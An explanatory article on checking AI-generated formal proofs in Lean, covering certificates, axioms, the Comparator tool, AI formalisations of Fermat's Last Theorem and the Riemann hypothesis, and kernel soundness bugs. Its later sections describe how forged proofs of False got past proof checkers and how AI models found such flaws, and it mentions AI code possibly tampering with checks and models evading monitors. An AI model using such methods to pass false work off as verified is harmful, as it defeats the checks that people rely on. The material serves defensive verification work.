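# Verifying AI-produced proofs and designs that people cannot fully understand

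## What is the difference between checking a result and understanding it?

People can establish that a result is correct without knowing why it is correct. A small example comes from Frank Nelson Cole, an American mathematician who showed in October 1903 that

2^67 − 1 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

Anyone can confirm Cole's factorization of 2^67 − 1 with pencil and paper, by doubling 2 sixty-six times, subtracting 1, and checking that the two factors multiply to the same number. This proves that the factorization is correct, but it doesn't show how Cole found the factors or why the number has these factors and no others.

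Finding the factors was the hard part. *On the Factoring of Large Numbers* (Cole, 1903), which Cole read to the American Mathematical Society, starts from the known result that every factor of 2^67 − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 or 135 when divided by 536. Cole searched the first sixteen million natural numbers for a factor and found none, because the smaller factor is about twelve times larger than that. Cole then tried to write the number as a difference of two squares, x² − y², which factors into (x + y)(x − y). Cole used remainders on division by small numbers to narrow down the possible values of x, until x = 381,015,982,504 gave the answer. In a popular story, Cole did the multiplication on a blackboard in total silence and later said the work had taken "three years of Sundays". The historian Leo Corry, in *Hunting Prime Numbers*, doubts the story because its only source is E. T. Bell,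 an unreliable author.

Verification means showing that a result meets a stated claim or requirement, whether or not anyone knows why it does. Comprehension, or understanding, means knowing why a result holds well enough to explain it, adapt it and say where it would stop holding. Multiplying Cole's factors verifies the claim but teaches nothing that would help with 2^71 − 1. Someone who follows the argument about remainders can adapt it to 2^71 − 1, and also knows that it needs a prime exponent. For example, 2^4 − 1 is 15, which has the factor 3, and 3 is not one more than a multiple of 4. Even that person could not explain why 193,707,721 in particular is a factor. Comprehension comes in degrees, and philosophers disagree about what it consists of.

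Feeling that you understand a result does not replace checking it. In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne published a list of the exponents n up to 257, including 67, for which he claimed 2^n − 1 is prime. Corry reports a historian's reconstruction in which Mersenne apparently required n to be 1 away from a power of 2 or 3 away from a power of 4. The number 67 fits this rule because it is 64 + 3, but the rule was wrong.

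Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that 2^67 − 1 is composite, meaning it has factors besides 1 and itself, but he didn't find any of them, according to PrimePages' *193707721*, an entry in an online reference on prime numbers. Anyone who doubted Lucas had to redo a long calculation. There was reason to doubt him, since Cole mentions that Lucas's calculations also indicated that 2^89 − 1 was composite, when it is prime. After Cole published the factors of 2^67 − 1 in 1903, nobody had to trust Lucas about that number, because anyone could multiply the factors to check.

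### Certificates, and why finding can be harder than checking

Cole's factors are an example of a certificate, which is extra information supplied with an answer that makes the answer easy to check. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, argue that programs for complex tasks should output a certificate with every answer. One of their examples works as a seating problem. A club has a list of pairs of members who refuse to share a table, and wants to know whether two tables are enough. If a program outputs only "no", the club has to trust the program. A better program adds a ring made up of an odd number of members, each of whom refuses to sit with the next. Going round the ring, people must alternate between the two tables, and with an odd number the last person lands at the same table as the first, whom that person also refuses to join. So no seating exists.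 (For a "yes", the certificate is simply a seating plan.)

The club does not need to know how the program found the ring, or that such a ring always exists when two tables are too few. It does need to see why the ring rules out a seating, and McConnell and colleagues insist on this as firmly as they insist that the check be simple. Verification therefore still requires some understanding of the check, though not of the result. If the ring has an even number of members, the club should reject the answer, but it cannot conclude that a seating exists, because the program may have given a bad certificate for a correct answer.

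Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, describes the gap between finding and checking with two classes of yes-or-no problem. P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input: n³, say, as opposed to 2^n. NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates that an algorithm can check that fast. In symbols, following Cook (2022), in *The P versus NP Problem*, a problem L is in NP if there are a fast checking procedure R and a fixed number k such that, for every input x,

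the answer for x is "yes" ⇔ there is a y with |y| ≤ |x|^k for which R(x, y) holds.

Here y is the certificate and |y| is its length. If the question is whether a number a is composite, y can be any divisor of a strictly between 1 and a.

Everything in P is also in NP, since a checker that can solve the problem doesn't need the certificate. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same, so that any problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, give the example of a Sudoku, which may take an hour to solve and seconds to check. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives a larger example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), which is to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed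 group means looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find one that is significantly faster than trying every possible group.

Most complexity theorists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has published a proof, so it is still a conjecture that finding a solution is harder in general than checking one. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that in November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of an algebraic version of the conjecture, a version that researchers had treated as a warm-up since the late 1970s. Aaronson now feels that a proof for P and NP themselves is not far off, but Fortnow does not expect to live to see one.

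The gap also depends on the exact question. Cook notes that a fast algorithm can decide whether a number is composite, but that no fast way to find its factors is known for ordinary computers. Lucas showed that 2^67 − 1 is composite without finding its factors, which Cole later found.

Mathematical proofs can show the same gap. Number theorists had tried for decades to prove that Landau–Siegel zeros, a hypothetical exception in the theory of prime numbers, do not exist. In October 2026 news spread that an OpenAI model had proved this in eight pages, and Ben Green of Oxford then shortened the argument to five. An expert can check five pages in a few hours, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) says in *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案*.

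### Claims with no short certificate

This helps only where a short certificate exists. A claim that something exists usually has one, and so does a claim that a general rule fails, because a single counterexample is enough. For example, Cole's factors disprove Mersenne's claim that 2^67 − 1 is prime. Claims about all cases are often much harder to certify. One can show that a logical formula is true for some values of its variables by listing those values, but showing that it is true for all values may take a very long argument. According to Cook, researchers conjecture that no proof system has short proofs for all formulas that are always true.

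One colouring problem includes a claim with a short proof and a claim whose only known proof is enormous. The problem is to colour whole numbers red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all get the same colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824, and a list of 7,824 colours proves it. It is impossible for the numbers up to 7,825. A computer search produced the certificate of impossibility in 2016. The certificate is about 200 terabytes, and checking it takes about two days on a computing cluster, according to *Truth Without Comprehension* (Yu and Jia, 2025). The paper also cites a 2-petabyte certificate for another problem in combinatorics. When there is no short certificate, a checker can sometimes verify more by questioning whoever supplied the answer.

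"This program is never harmful" is harder to verify. One harmful run refutes it, but proving it requires ruling out harm on every input and in every situation, and tests cover only some of these. No general method can do this even for much simpler properties. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program will ever stop. Running a program long enough will show that it stops, if it does, but there may be no comparable way to show that it runs forever. People can still prove many things about particular programs, but to prove that one is harmless they must first define "harmful" precisely, and their definition will leave out any harm they didn't think of. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) raises a related problem for monitoring AI models. Monitors look for things that people can specify, such as deception, but a model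 might rely on distinctions for which people have no concept.

### Formal proofs and the software that checks them

Most theorems are claims about all cases, but many have a proof short enough to check. An ordinary paper leaves many steps of a proof to the reader, while a formal proof states every step in a precise language so that software can check each one against fixed rules of logic. Cook observes that because computers can recognise formal proofs quickly, a practical algorithm showing that P = NP would let them find a proof of any theorem that has one of reasonable length, though people might not understand it at first. AI systems now find many such proofs without that algorithm. No comparable procedure exists for checking whether people will understand a proof.

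Mathematicians write and check formal proofs in a proof assistant. Lean is the one most popular with mathematicians, as Taylor (2026) notes in *Lean for the working mathematician*. Every proof has to pass a final check by Lean's kernel, a small part of the system, as Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche*. Human experts review Mathlib, Lean's community-maintained library of definitions and theorems.

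A formal statement is a claim written in the proof assistant's language, separate from its proof. Lean will accept a false statement as long as it is well formed; only the attempt to prove it will fail. Autoformalisation is the use of AI to translate ordinary mathematical writing into a formal language. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome large-scale autoformalisation but fear lasting damage if people do it hastily. For a program or a device, the counterpart of a formal statement is a specification, a precise description of what it must do.

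### What a successful check depends on

Suppose that a proof assistant accepts a proof, or that a design passes its tests. What people may conclude from this depends on a chain of four links:

1. Somebody ran the check correctly, and on the whole result.
2. The checker is sound, so it does not accept false results.
3. The stated claim matches what people meant.
4. The claim is the one that matters.

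Just running the check can require a powerful computer. Anthropic asked the mathematician Kevin Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but his computer ran out of memory. He would not make any claim about the proof until Anthropic had lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory (Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026).

Soundness is not guaranteed either. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), reports that AI agents have become very good at finding faults in software, including Lean's kernel. Lean's developers published two accounts of kernel bugs in August 2026.

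No kernel can settle whether the stated claim matches the intended one. Lean's own manual says that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement somebody had in mind (The Lean Language Reference, *Validating a Lean Proof*). Bill Gasarch, who co-writes the blog Computational Complexity, worries less about bugs in Lean than about people or AI systems coding a theorem wrongly, so that Lean checks a proof of something else (*AI, Math, the document-drop*, 2026). In October 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of AI-written mathematics in which 290 theorems came with Lean code. By Xena's count, the code for around 38 of them does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

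A claim can be true, proved and exactly as intended, and still not be the one that matters. For example, a brake controller may provably meet a specification that leaves out icy roads. In mathematics the shortfall is usually milder. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that in November 2026 two mathematicians announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, than the one OpenAI had released in September. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists four questions that Buzzard recommends asking about AI-written Lean code. They concern running the check, the kernel and the statement. Examining the code cannot establish whether the theorem was the one worth proving.

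If a link fails, the result may still be true, but people have lost their reason for believing it. Software can do much of the work on the first two links. The other two require somebody to understand the claim, even if nobody understands the proof.

For most of the history of mathematics, the difference between checking a proof and understanding it mattered less, because whoever found a proof usually understood a good part of it. OpenAI released 722 papers in October, and the next day Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human, though some came with Lean certificates. In November, several machine checks of an AI-found proof of the Riemann hypothesis finished within about a day, while the readable account in Rubinstein (2026), *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, had reached 265 pages and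 still relied on thirteen unproved hypotheses.

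## How does a computer check a proof that nobody can read?

Lean checks a proof by checking that an expression has the right type. Programmers use types to distinguish kinds of things. The number 5 has the type ℕ, the natural numbers. A function that takes one natural number and returns another has the type ℕ → ℕ. If a program passes text to that function, the type checker reports an error before the program runs.

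In Lean, a mathematical statement is a type too. Its members are the proofs of the statement, so proving the statement means writing an expression, called a term, that has the statement as its type. A false statement is a type with no members. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, and Lean writes the statement with the same arrow, A → B. A proof that every natural number has some property is a function that takes a number n and returns a proof that n has the property.

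The kernel therefore only has to take a term and a statement, work out the term's type from fixed rules, and accept the proof if that type is the statement. The result doesn't depend on how the term was produced.

### A small theorem from start to finish

Take the theorem that if A and B both hold, then B and A both hold. In Lean it can look like this:

```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) (h : A ∧ B) : B ∧ A :=
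  And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)
```

`Prop` is the type of all statements, so A and B can be any two statements. The symbol ∧ means "and", and h is a proof of A ∧ B, which the theorem assumes. The claim, B ∧ A, comes after the last single colon. The proof comes after `:=` and uses three rules:

- `And.left` turns a proof of P ∧ Q into a proof of P.
- `And.right` turns a proof of P ∧ Q into a proof of Q.
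- `And.intro` turns a proof of P and a proof of Q, in that order, into a proof of P ∧ Q.

The kernel works from the inside out:

1. h has type A ∧ B, by assumption.
2. `And.right h` therefore has type B.
3. `And.left h` has type A.
4. `And.intro` receives a proof of B and then a proof of A, so the whole term has type B ∧ A.
5. The claim is also B ∧ A, so the kernel accepts the proof.

If `And.left h` came first and `And.right h` second, each step would still follow the rules, but the term would have type A ∧ B. The kernel would reject it here because it is a valid proof of a different statement.

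Later proofs can cite `swap` by name, and the kernel then uses only its statement, because it has already checked the proof. The kernel checks a long formal proof one theorem at a time, using only the statements that each theorem's proof cites. No step requires understanding the whole argument or knowing what A and B mean. A longer proof takes more time and memory to check, but the individual steps are no harder.

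The kernel can also calculate. Cole's factorization from 1903 is a one-line theorem:

```
theorem cole : 2^67 - 1 = 193707721 * 761838257287 := rfl
```

Here `rfl` is short for reflexivity, the rule that everything equals itself. The kernel evaluates both sides, gets the same number, and accepts.

People rarely write large terms by hand. They use tactics, which are commands that run small programs to search for a term. For example, the tactic `omega` handles simple arithmetic with whole numbers. A tactic may contain bugs, and an AI system may have guessed, but the kernel still has to check the resulting term. If the kernel is sound and accepts the term, the statement follows from the axioms however the proof was produced, as Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*.

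### Axioms and missing steps

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard ones. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat related objects as one, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same number. `Classical.choice` picks a member of any type that has at least one, even if nobody can say which.

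Anyone can add further axioms, and the kernel will accept them. Someone could declare the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Lean's `#print axioms` command exposes this by listing every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. For `swap` the list is empty. On the Lean users' forum, Jason Rute (2025) accepted that an axiom might sometimes stand in for an important earlier result that is too hard to formalise, but he thought each extra axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

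The same command exposes unfinished proofs. An author who wants to postpone a proof can write `sorry` in its place, and Lean will compile the file with a warning. `sorry` relies on a special axiom that can prove any statement, so if a theorem depends on a `sorry`, even one deep in a library, its axiom list will include that axiom.

### Compiling, exporting and comparing

A computer compiles a Lean library one file at a time, processing each file after the files it depends on. For each theorem, it runs the tactics, builds the term, passes the term to the kernel and saves the result. If a library compiles without errors, the kernel has normally checked it once already.

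There are good reasons to want more than that. Lean code can run other programs while it compiles. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who looked at Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, recounts on Xena that he put the code in a sandbox (a sealed-off part of the computer) because AI-generated code could in theory delete all his files. Malicious code could also try to interfere with the check itself, and the kernel might have a bug.

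A program called lean4export helps with both problems by writing all the finished terms to a data file. The file contains no executable code, and checkers written by other people can read it. Breitner, who wrote one of these checkers, says Lean's developers strongly recommend using several, in the hope that a bug in one will not be in the others.

A library can pass these checks without proving the intended theorem. For example, a file could define its own `RiemannHypothesis` to mean 1 + 1 = 2, and then prove that. The file would compile, every kernel would accept the proof, and the axiom list would show nothing wrong. Comparator, which Lean's developers launched in June 2026, catches this kind of substitution. It takes the library and a "challenge", a short, readable file that states the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. Comparator confirms that the library's theorem matches the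 challenge, including every definition the statement depends on, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. It then has the kernel check the exported proof. According to Lean's *Comparator*, the tool needs a sandboxing program and lean4export, and it can also run a second kernel called nanoda. People still have to judge whether the challenge states the theorem they care about.

### What it takes to run a check: Fermat's Last Theorem

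Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians had accepted a proof for three decades before a computer checked one in full. Andrew Wiles submitted a first version in 1993 that contained an error, which he repaired with his former student Richard Taylor. The proof Wiles published in 1995 ran to 129 pages, and Bailey (2026) notes in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* that verifying it took months of painstaking work.

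In September 2026 Anthropic announced that one of its internal models had formalised the theorem. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* that the work took 11 days and produced 13 million lines of Lean. That is about 100,000 lines for every page of Wiles's paper, but the comparison is a little unfair because the paper relies on many earlier results that its readers could look up. A formal proof has to include all of them, except for those that Mathlib already contains. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard lists some of what the model had to build, including Fontaine theory, which the proof uses to study certain symmetries of numbers, and a good part of Barry Mazur's work on elliptic curves. The model followed a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument rather than the more modern proof that Buzzard had been formalising.

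The proof was well known, an exposition of it had been published, and Buzzard, who checked the code, knew the subject about as well as anyone. Even so, he could compile the code only on a large machine that Anthropic lent him, which is not ideal because Anthropic had also produced the code. Anyone with similar hardware can repeat the check, but few people have it.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

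For the Riemann hypothesis there was no earlier proof to follow. Bernhard Riemann formulated it in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and which mathematicians extend to all complex numbers s except 1. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and these are the "trivial" zeros. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part ½, so that they all lie on one vertical line in the complex plane. This gives the best possible control over how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value, and Maier notes that thousands of published results assume it.

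On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. He published a four-page note and the Lean code, but no paper. The note describes the mathematics only in fragments.

Volunteers who unpacked the code counted 175,187 files, about 17 million lines, and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas (smaller results on the way to a theorem). Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that the code is seven times the size of Mathlib and that only one file contained comments, while Maier reports that none did.

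Alpöge also wrote that he had chosen not to publish a prose version drafted with Claude. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives its length as about 60,000 pages. Alpöge had first said it was more than 250,000 pages, and that number spread quickly, but on 23 November he admitted that it was a joke and that he had made the text as long as he could. The correction doesn't affect the verification, because nobody had relied on the prose.

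The size is also less extreme when compared with another Lean project from the same month, which verified the hypothesis only for zeros up to a height of 10⁸ above the real axis, a result nobody had doubted. That project took 240 million lines and 240,000 hours of processor time on a supercomputer, according to a post by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026). Alpöge's proof covers all the zeros in about a fourteenth as many lines.

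### What the formal statement says

People need to read only a tiny part of the code. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the files, shows that two of them contain the whole claim. One defines four propositions, and the other proves them, along with Mathlib's own `RiemannHypothesis`, by citing theorems from the remaining 175,185 files.

Mathlib's statement is about every complex number s, and it has three conditions:

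- `riemannZeta s = 0`, so s is a zero of the zeta function.
- `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)`, so s is not one of the trivial zeros. Since n can be 0, the excluded numbers start at −2.
- `s ≠ 1`. The zeta function has no value at 1, but functions in Lean need a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one there, and this condition sets that point aside.

The conclusion is `s.re = 1 / 2`, which means that the real part of s is ½.

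A reader also has to trust Mathlib's definition of `riemannZeta`. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports on the project that put the zeta function and a formal statement of the hypothesis into Mathlib. Both were there well over a year before Alpöge's announcement, so nobody could have tailored the statement to fit this proof.

The other four theorems extend the result to Dirichlet L-functions, which are similar to the zeta function and determine how primes are distributed in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Many mathematicians use the name "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" for a claim about much broader families of functions, and the code does not prove that claim.

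### Who checked it, and with what

Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled the code on the day of the release, and Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University did so after him, according to the account in Torres. By that evening, most of the checks that Sutherland (2026) lists in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* had finished:

| Check | Result on 20 November | Finished (UTC) |
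|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | no errors | 16:43 |
| Pass every compiled file through Lean's kernel again | all accepted | about 18:17 |
| nanoda, a kernel written in Rust, on the exported proof | accepted | 19:05 |
| con-leche, Breitner's checker, on the exported proof | accepted | 21:19 |
| con-leche's comparison of the theorems with the challenge | all five match | 21:19 |
| lean4lean, another independent kernel, on the compiled files | all accepted | about 21:55 |
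| Lean's own kernels on the exported proof | still running | – |
| Comparator, from start to finish | still running | – |

The five theorems depend only on the three standard axioms. The copy of Mathlib was byte-for-byte identical to the official one, so the definitions in the statement were the ones people had reviewed.

The exported proof takes up about 62 gigabytes. con-leche checked it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and nanoda took about 28 minutes on 80. Lean's own kernels take much longer because they can use only one thread.

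A few checkers did not produce a result at first. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36 could not check the proof because it used a construction they did not support, but a newer version of con-leche accepted it. Five files hit lean4lean's default step limit and passed once Sutherland raised it. No checker found an error in the proof. Running several checkers was worthwhile because, as Maier points out, some of the code uses tactics that skip Lean's usual preliminary checks, which leaves the kernel as the only safeguard.

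Rubinstein, at the University of Waterloo, repeated the compilation, the listing of axioms, the second pass through Lean's kernel and the nanoda run. That run checked 1,484,729 declarations (definitions and theorems) on which the five results depend. All four checks had finished without errors by 21 November.

Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic tool, so an Anthropic model helped to check a proof that Claude had helped to produce. The verdicts come from the kernels, so the evidence doesn't rest on the model's opinion of the proof, which would be a serious weakness. Both mathematicians also published what others need to repeat the runs. Dozens of people reported compiling the code and getting the same exported proof, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

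That document is the closest thing to an official ruling. The two communities published it on 21 November, the day after the release, and said they had "full confidence" in the proof. They answered yes to Buzzard's four questions about AI-written Lean code: whether the statement was correct, whether the library compiled, whether it proved that statement, and whether the proof was valid. Two tools, Comparator and con-leche, had confirmed that the theorem was exactly Mathlib's. The communities also stressed that con-leche and con-ron come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false result. Sutherland told *Scientific American* that the chance of anything fishy was "approximately zero".

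The communities' statement and Maier's account seem to conflict on one point. The communities list Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof. According to Maier, Lean's default kernel and a "paranoid" variant had still not produced a result on that export by the morning of 22 November, and neither had the kernel stages of Comparator, which Buzzard had said he was waiting for. The discrepancy has limited importance because Lean's kernel had already accepted every compiled file, and the missing step was a second check by the same kernel on the exported version.

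### A shorter proof settles the matter

The first full Comparator verdict that Rubinstein reports on these five theorems came on 26 November, for a different proof. The day before, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to rewrite the whole development in about 76,000 lines, keeping the same five theorem statements. Comparator confirmed that the theorems matched the challenge. Six kernels then accepted the proof, including the default and paranoid ones that had been running on the original. This took five hours. Rubinstein had to run Comparator without its sandbox, which the Waterloo computers do not allow, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs gave the same verdict.

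One correct proof is enough to establish the Riemann hypothesis, so after 26 November the unfinished runs would only have added to the evidence about the original code. That code had already passed an indirect test. Volunteers had combined it with an existing formalisation to prove Robin's inequality, a statement about sums of divisors that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, and Maier reports that the combined proof had passed a full Comparator run.

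The shorter proof also takes far less computing to check. Jay reports that the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine. The short version takes one or two hours on a computer with 12 cores and 24 gigabytes of memory, if Mathlib is already compiled. More people can therefore check the result on their own computers, whereas Buzzard had to borrow a machine for Fermat.

Volunteers had already tried to shrink the original by deleting everything that the final theorems did not use. Jay reports that this would have removed only about 8 per cent of the code, and that the trimmed version never compiled. The final argument takes up only 6.6 per cent of the code, but most of the rest builds mathematical tools that the argument needs, many of them well established but missing from Mathlib. To get down to 76,000 lines, Sernau's team had to restructure the proof. The kernel checks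 the new version from scratch, so they didn't have to show that it followed the old argument.

Jay estimates that the short version is equivalent to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. That assumes the original was equivalent to 250,000 pages, a figure Alpöge gave as a joke. With the corrected figure of 60,000, the same calculation gives about 310 pages. Neither estimate is reliable, because Sernau's team wrote the compact code to be as short as possible, and a page of explanation may cover far fewer lines of it than of the original. The team also released a documented edition of about 300,000 lines for human readers.

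### What people can explain so far

Mathematicians can explain the theorem's statement and the last part of the proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide to the code, divides the argument into three stages.

The first stage is an estimate. It concerns a quantity G(x) that measures how far a weighted sum over primes and their powers strays from its expected value. For certain combinations of such sums, and for any small positive number ε, the proof establishes that

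G(x) ≤ x^(1/2 + 9ε)

for every x between Y and Y^(3/2), where Y can be as large as one likes. The second stage is analysis. A zero with real part greater than ½ would leave a trace in these sums that the bound rules out, so no such zero exists. The third stage uses a symmetry of the zeta function. Its nontrivial zeros come in pairs that mirror each other across the line with real part ½, so if there are none to the right of the line, there are none to the left.

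The second and third stages rely on well-understood methods. For the guide, they were also checked separately in Lean, with the estimate as an assumption, and two kernels accepted the deduction of the Riemann hypothesis. A formal proof also lets readers who don't understand the whole argument split it at a chosen point and confirm that everything after that point follows from what came before. They then know exactly which part they still have to understand.

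That part is the estimate. According to Alpöge's note, the argument comes from Sergei Stepanov's method for proving an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. The method uses polynomials with zeros of high multiplicity, meaning that the same zero is repeated many times, as the zero at 1 is in (x − 1)³. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to multiplicity. The decisive idea, which Alpöge credits to Claude, was to imitate it with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. The chain's length grows with the square root of the length of the prime sum. A specialist could use this outline to decide where to look, but it doesn't explain why the estimate holds.

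Rubinstein's guide, which Claude and two other AI systems helped to write, has the same gap. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from a main inequality and works out the simplest case of the construction in full. But the inequality depends on the thirteen unproved hypotheses, for which the guide refers readers to the Lean code. Sutherland, who had done as much as anyone to verify the proof, told *Scientific American* that there was "much work to be done to understand the mathematical details" (quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities*, 2026).

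Results that have passed the same kind of check can differ greatly in how well people understand them. On the day of the release, Tao (2026) listed three new AI-assisted results from most to least "digested" in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. All three came with Lean proofs, and Alpöge had worked on each. The most digested was a proof that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can break down in finite time. It has a paper that people can read. Next came a similar result for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction. Its paper is "technically human-readable" and its general strategy is clear, but Tao thought it needed more work to become a properly written proof. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only in Lean.

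Tao expected that digesting the proof would take some time, but noted that there was at least a human author who could help. Alpöge can give only limited help for now. He guided the search for the proof, but he has written that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument. He expects others to simplify it massively, and he plans to give talks and write it up properly.

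## Can the proof checker be wrong or be fooled?

In July 2026 Lean accepted a proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture is about a procedure that halves a number if it is even, or multiplies it by 3 and adds 1 if it is odd, and then repeats with the result. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1, and extensive testing has found no exception.

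On 25 July Ramana Kumar published the "disproof", which he had produced with help from AI. It contained no `sorry` and depended on no axioms, and the independent kernel nanoda also accepted it. But it wasn't valid. According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), it exploited a soundness bug, a fault that lets a proof checker accept a proof of something false. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's code to a short proof of `False`, a statement that should have no proof, and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later.

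A single proof of `False` makes a checker useless, because every statement follows from a contradiction, including the Collatz conjecture. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) used such a proof to show that 0 = 1, with Lean's checking on its strictest setting and an empty axiom list.

### How the false proof got through

The bug was in the kernel's handling of inductive types, which are types defined by listing the ways to build their members. For example, a list is either empty or an item followed by a shorter list. These definitions can be nested, as when a family tree is defined as a person together with a list of smaller family trees. To check a nested definition, Lean's kernel generates an auxiliary type, in this case one for lists of family trees, and works with that.

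Types can also have parameters, as "list of numbers" has the parameter "numbers". Some are phantom parameters, which appear in the type's name but are not used to build its members. The kernel dropped phantom parameters when it generated the auxiliary type and checked only that type, so it never checked them. In Kumar's proof, a phantom parameter contained an expression that broke the typing rules, and the proof derived a contradiction from it.

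nanoda did check that spot, but it had an unrelated bug. Some expressions take a component out of a structure, as `And.left` takes the first half out of a proof of A ∧ B. nanoda did not verify that such an expression named the right kind of structure. The expression in the forged proof was one that this second bug let through. nanoda's bug had a fix a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

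Nobody is likely to trigger the kernel bug by accident, because the part of Lean that turns what people type into terms checks phantom parameters. The forged proof avoided that check by running a program that passed the definition straight to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting such programs, but de Moura thinks this would be misguided, because an attacker could also write the compiled files directly or tamper with the computer's memory. The kernel has to be able to reject bad definitions on its own. Lean's release notes for 28 July 2026 warn that a forged proof could exploit the bug even when people used Comparator.

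The bug therefore gives little reason to doubt theorems that people proved in good faith. It is more serious when someone would gain from getting a false proof accepted, or when safety depends on a proof. Brossard points out that governments certify some security products, such as operating systems for smart cards, based partly on formal proofs. Anyone who used Lean for such a proof should check it again with the repaired kernel. The US government's National Vulnerability Database, which lists software flaws, now has an entry for the bug, *CVE-2026-72844*.

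### More bugs in August

Kumar's bug was the second kernel bug that month. On 22 July Lean's developers patched one that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, according to Lean's release notes for that day. After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI examined the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity and found several more mistakes. Lean's release notes for 10 August list twelve kernel changes. Five of them fix soundness bugs, including Hulin's and Kumar's, and a sixth fixes a possible one.

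Selsam then used OpenAI's internal models to find three more ways to prove `False`. Lean's release notes for 21 August describe the repairs.

One bug came from a shortcut in how the kernel decides whether two expressions are equal. The kernel's test never calls different expressions equal, but it sometimes fails to recognise equal ones. To save time, the kernel stored its earlier answers and combined them, so if it had found that a = b and b = c, it took a = c as settled. That inference is correct, but it meant the kernel's answer to the same question could depend on what it had checked before. An OpenAI agent used this inconsistency to produce two different proofs of `False`, both of which nanoda rejected.

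Another bug was in the test for whether something is a proposition. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. One can prove "some number is even" with 2 or with 4, so Lean must not let anyone extract the number from a proof, or it would follow that 2 equals 4. When the kernel could not determine whether something was a proposition, the test returned "no" instead of rejecting the term, which disabled this safeguard. nanoda accepted the false proof as well.

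The last of Selsam's bugs was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that manages a program's memory. The runtime counts how many places are using each object in memory. The count was a 32-bit number, which wraps round to zero after about 4.3 billion. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, a proof could force the count to wrap, so that the runtime discarded an object still in use. An attacker could extend this into a proof of `False`. Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime, such as nanoda, were unaffected.

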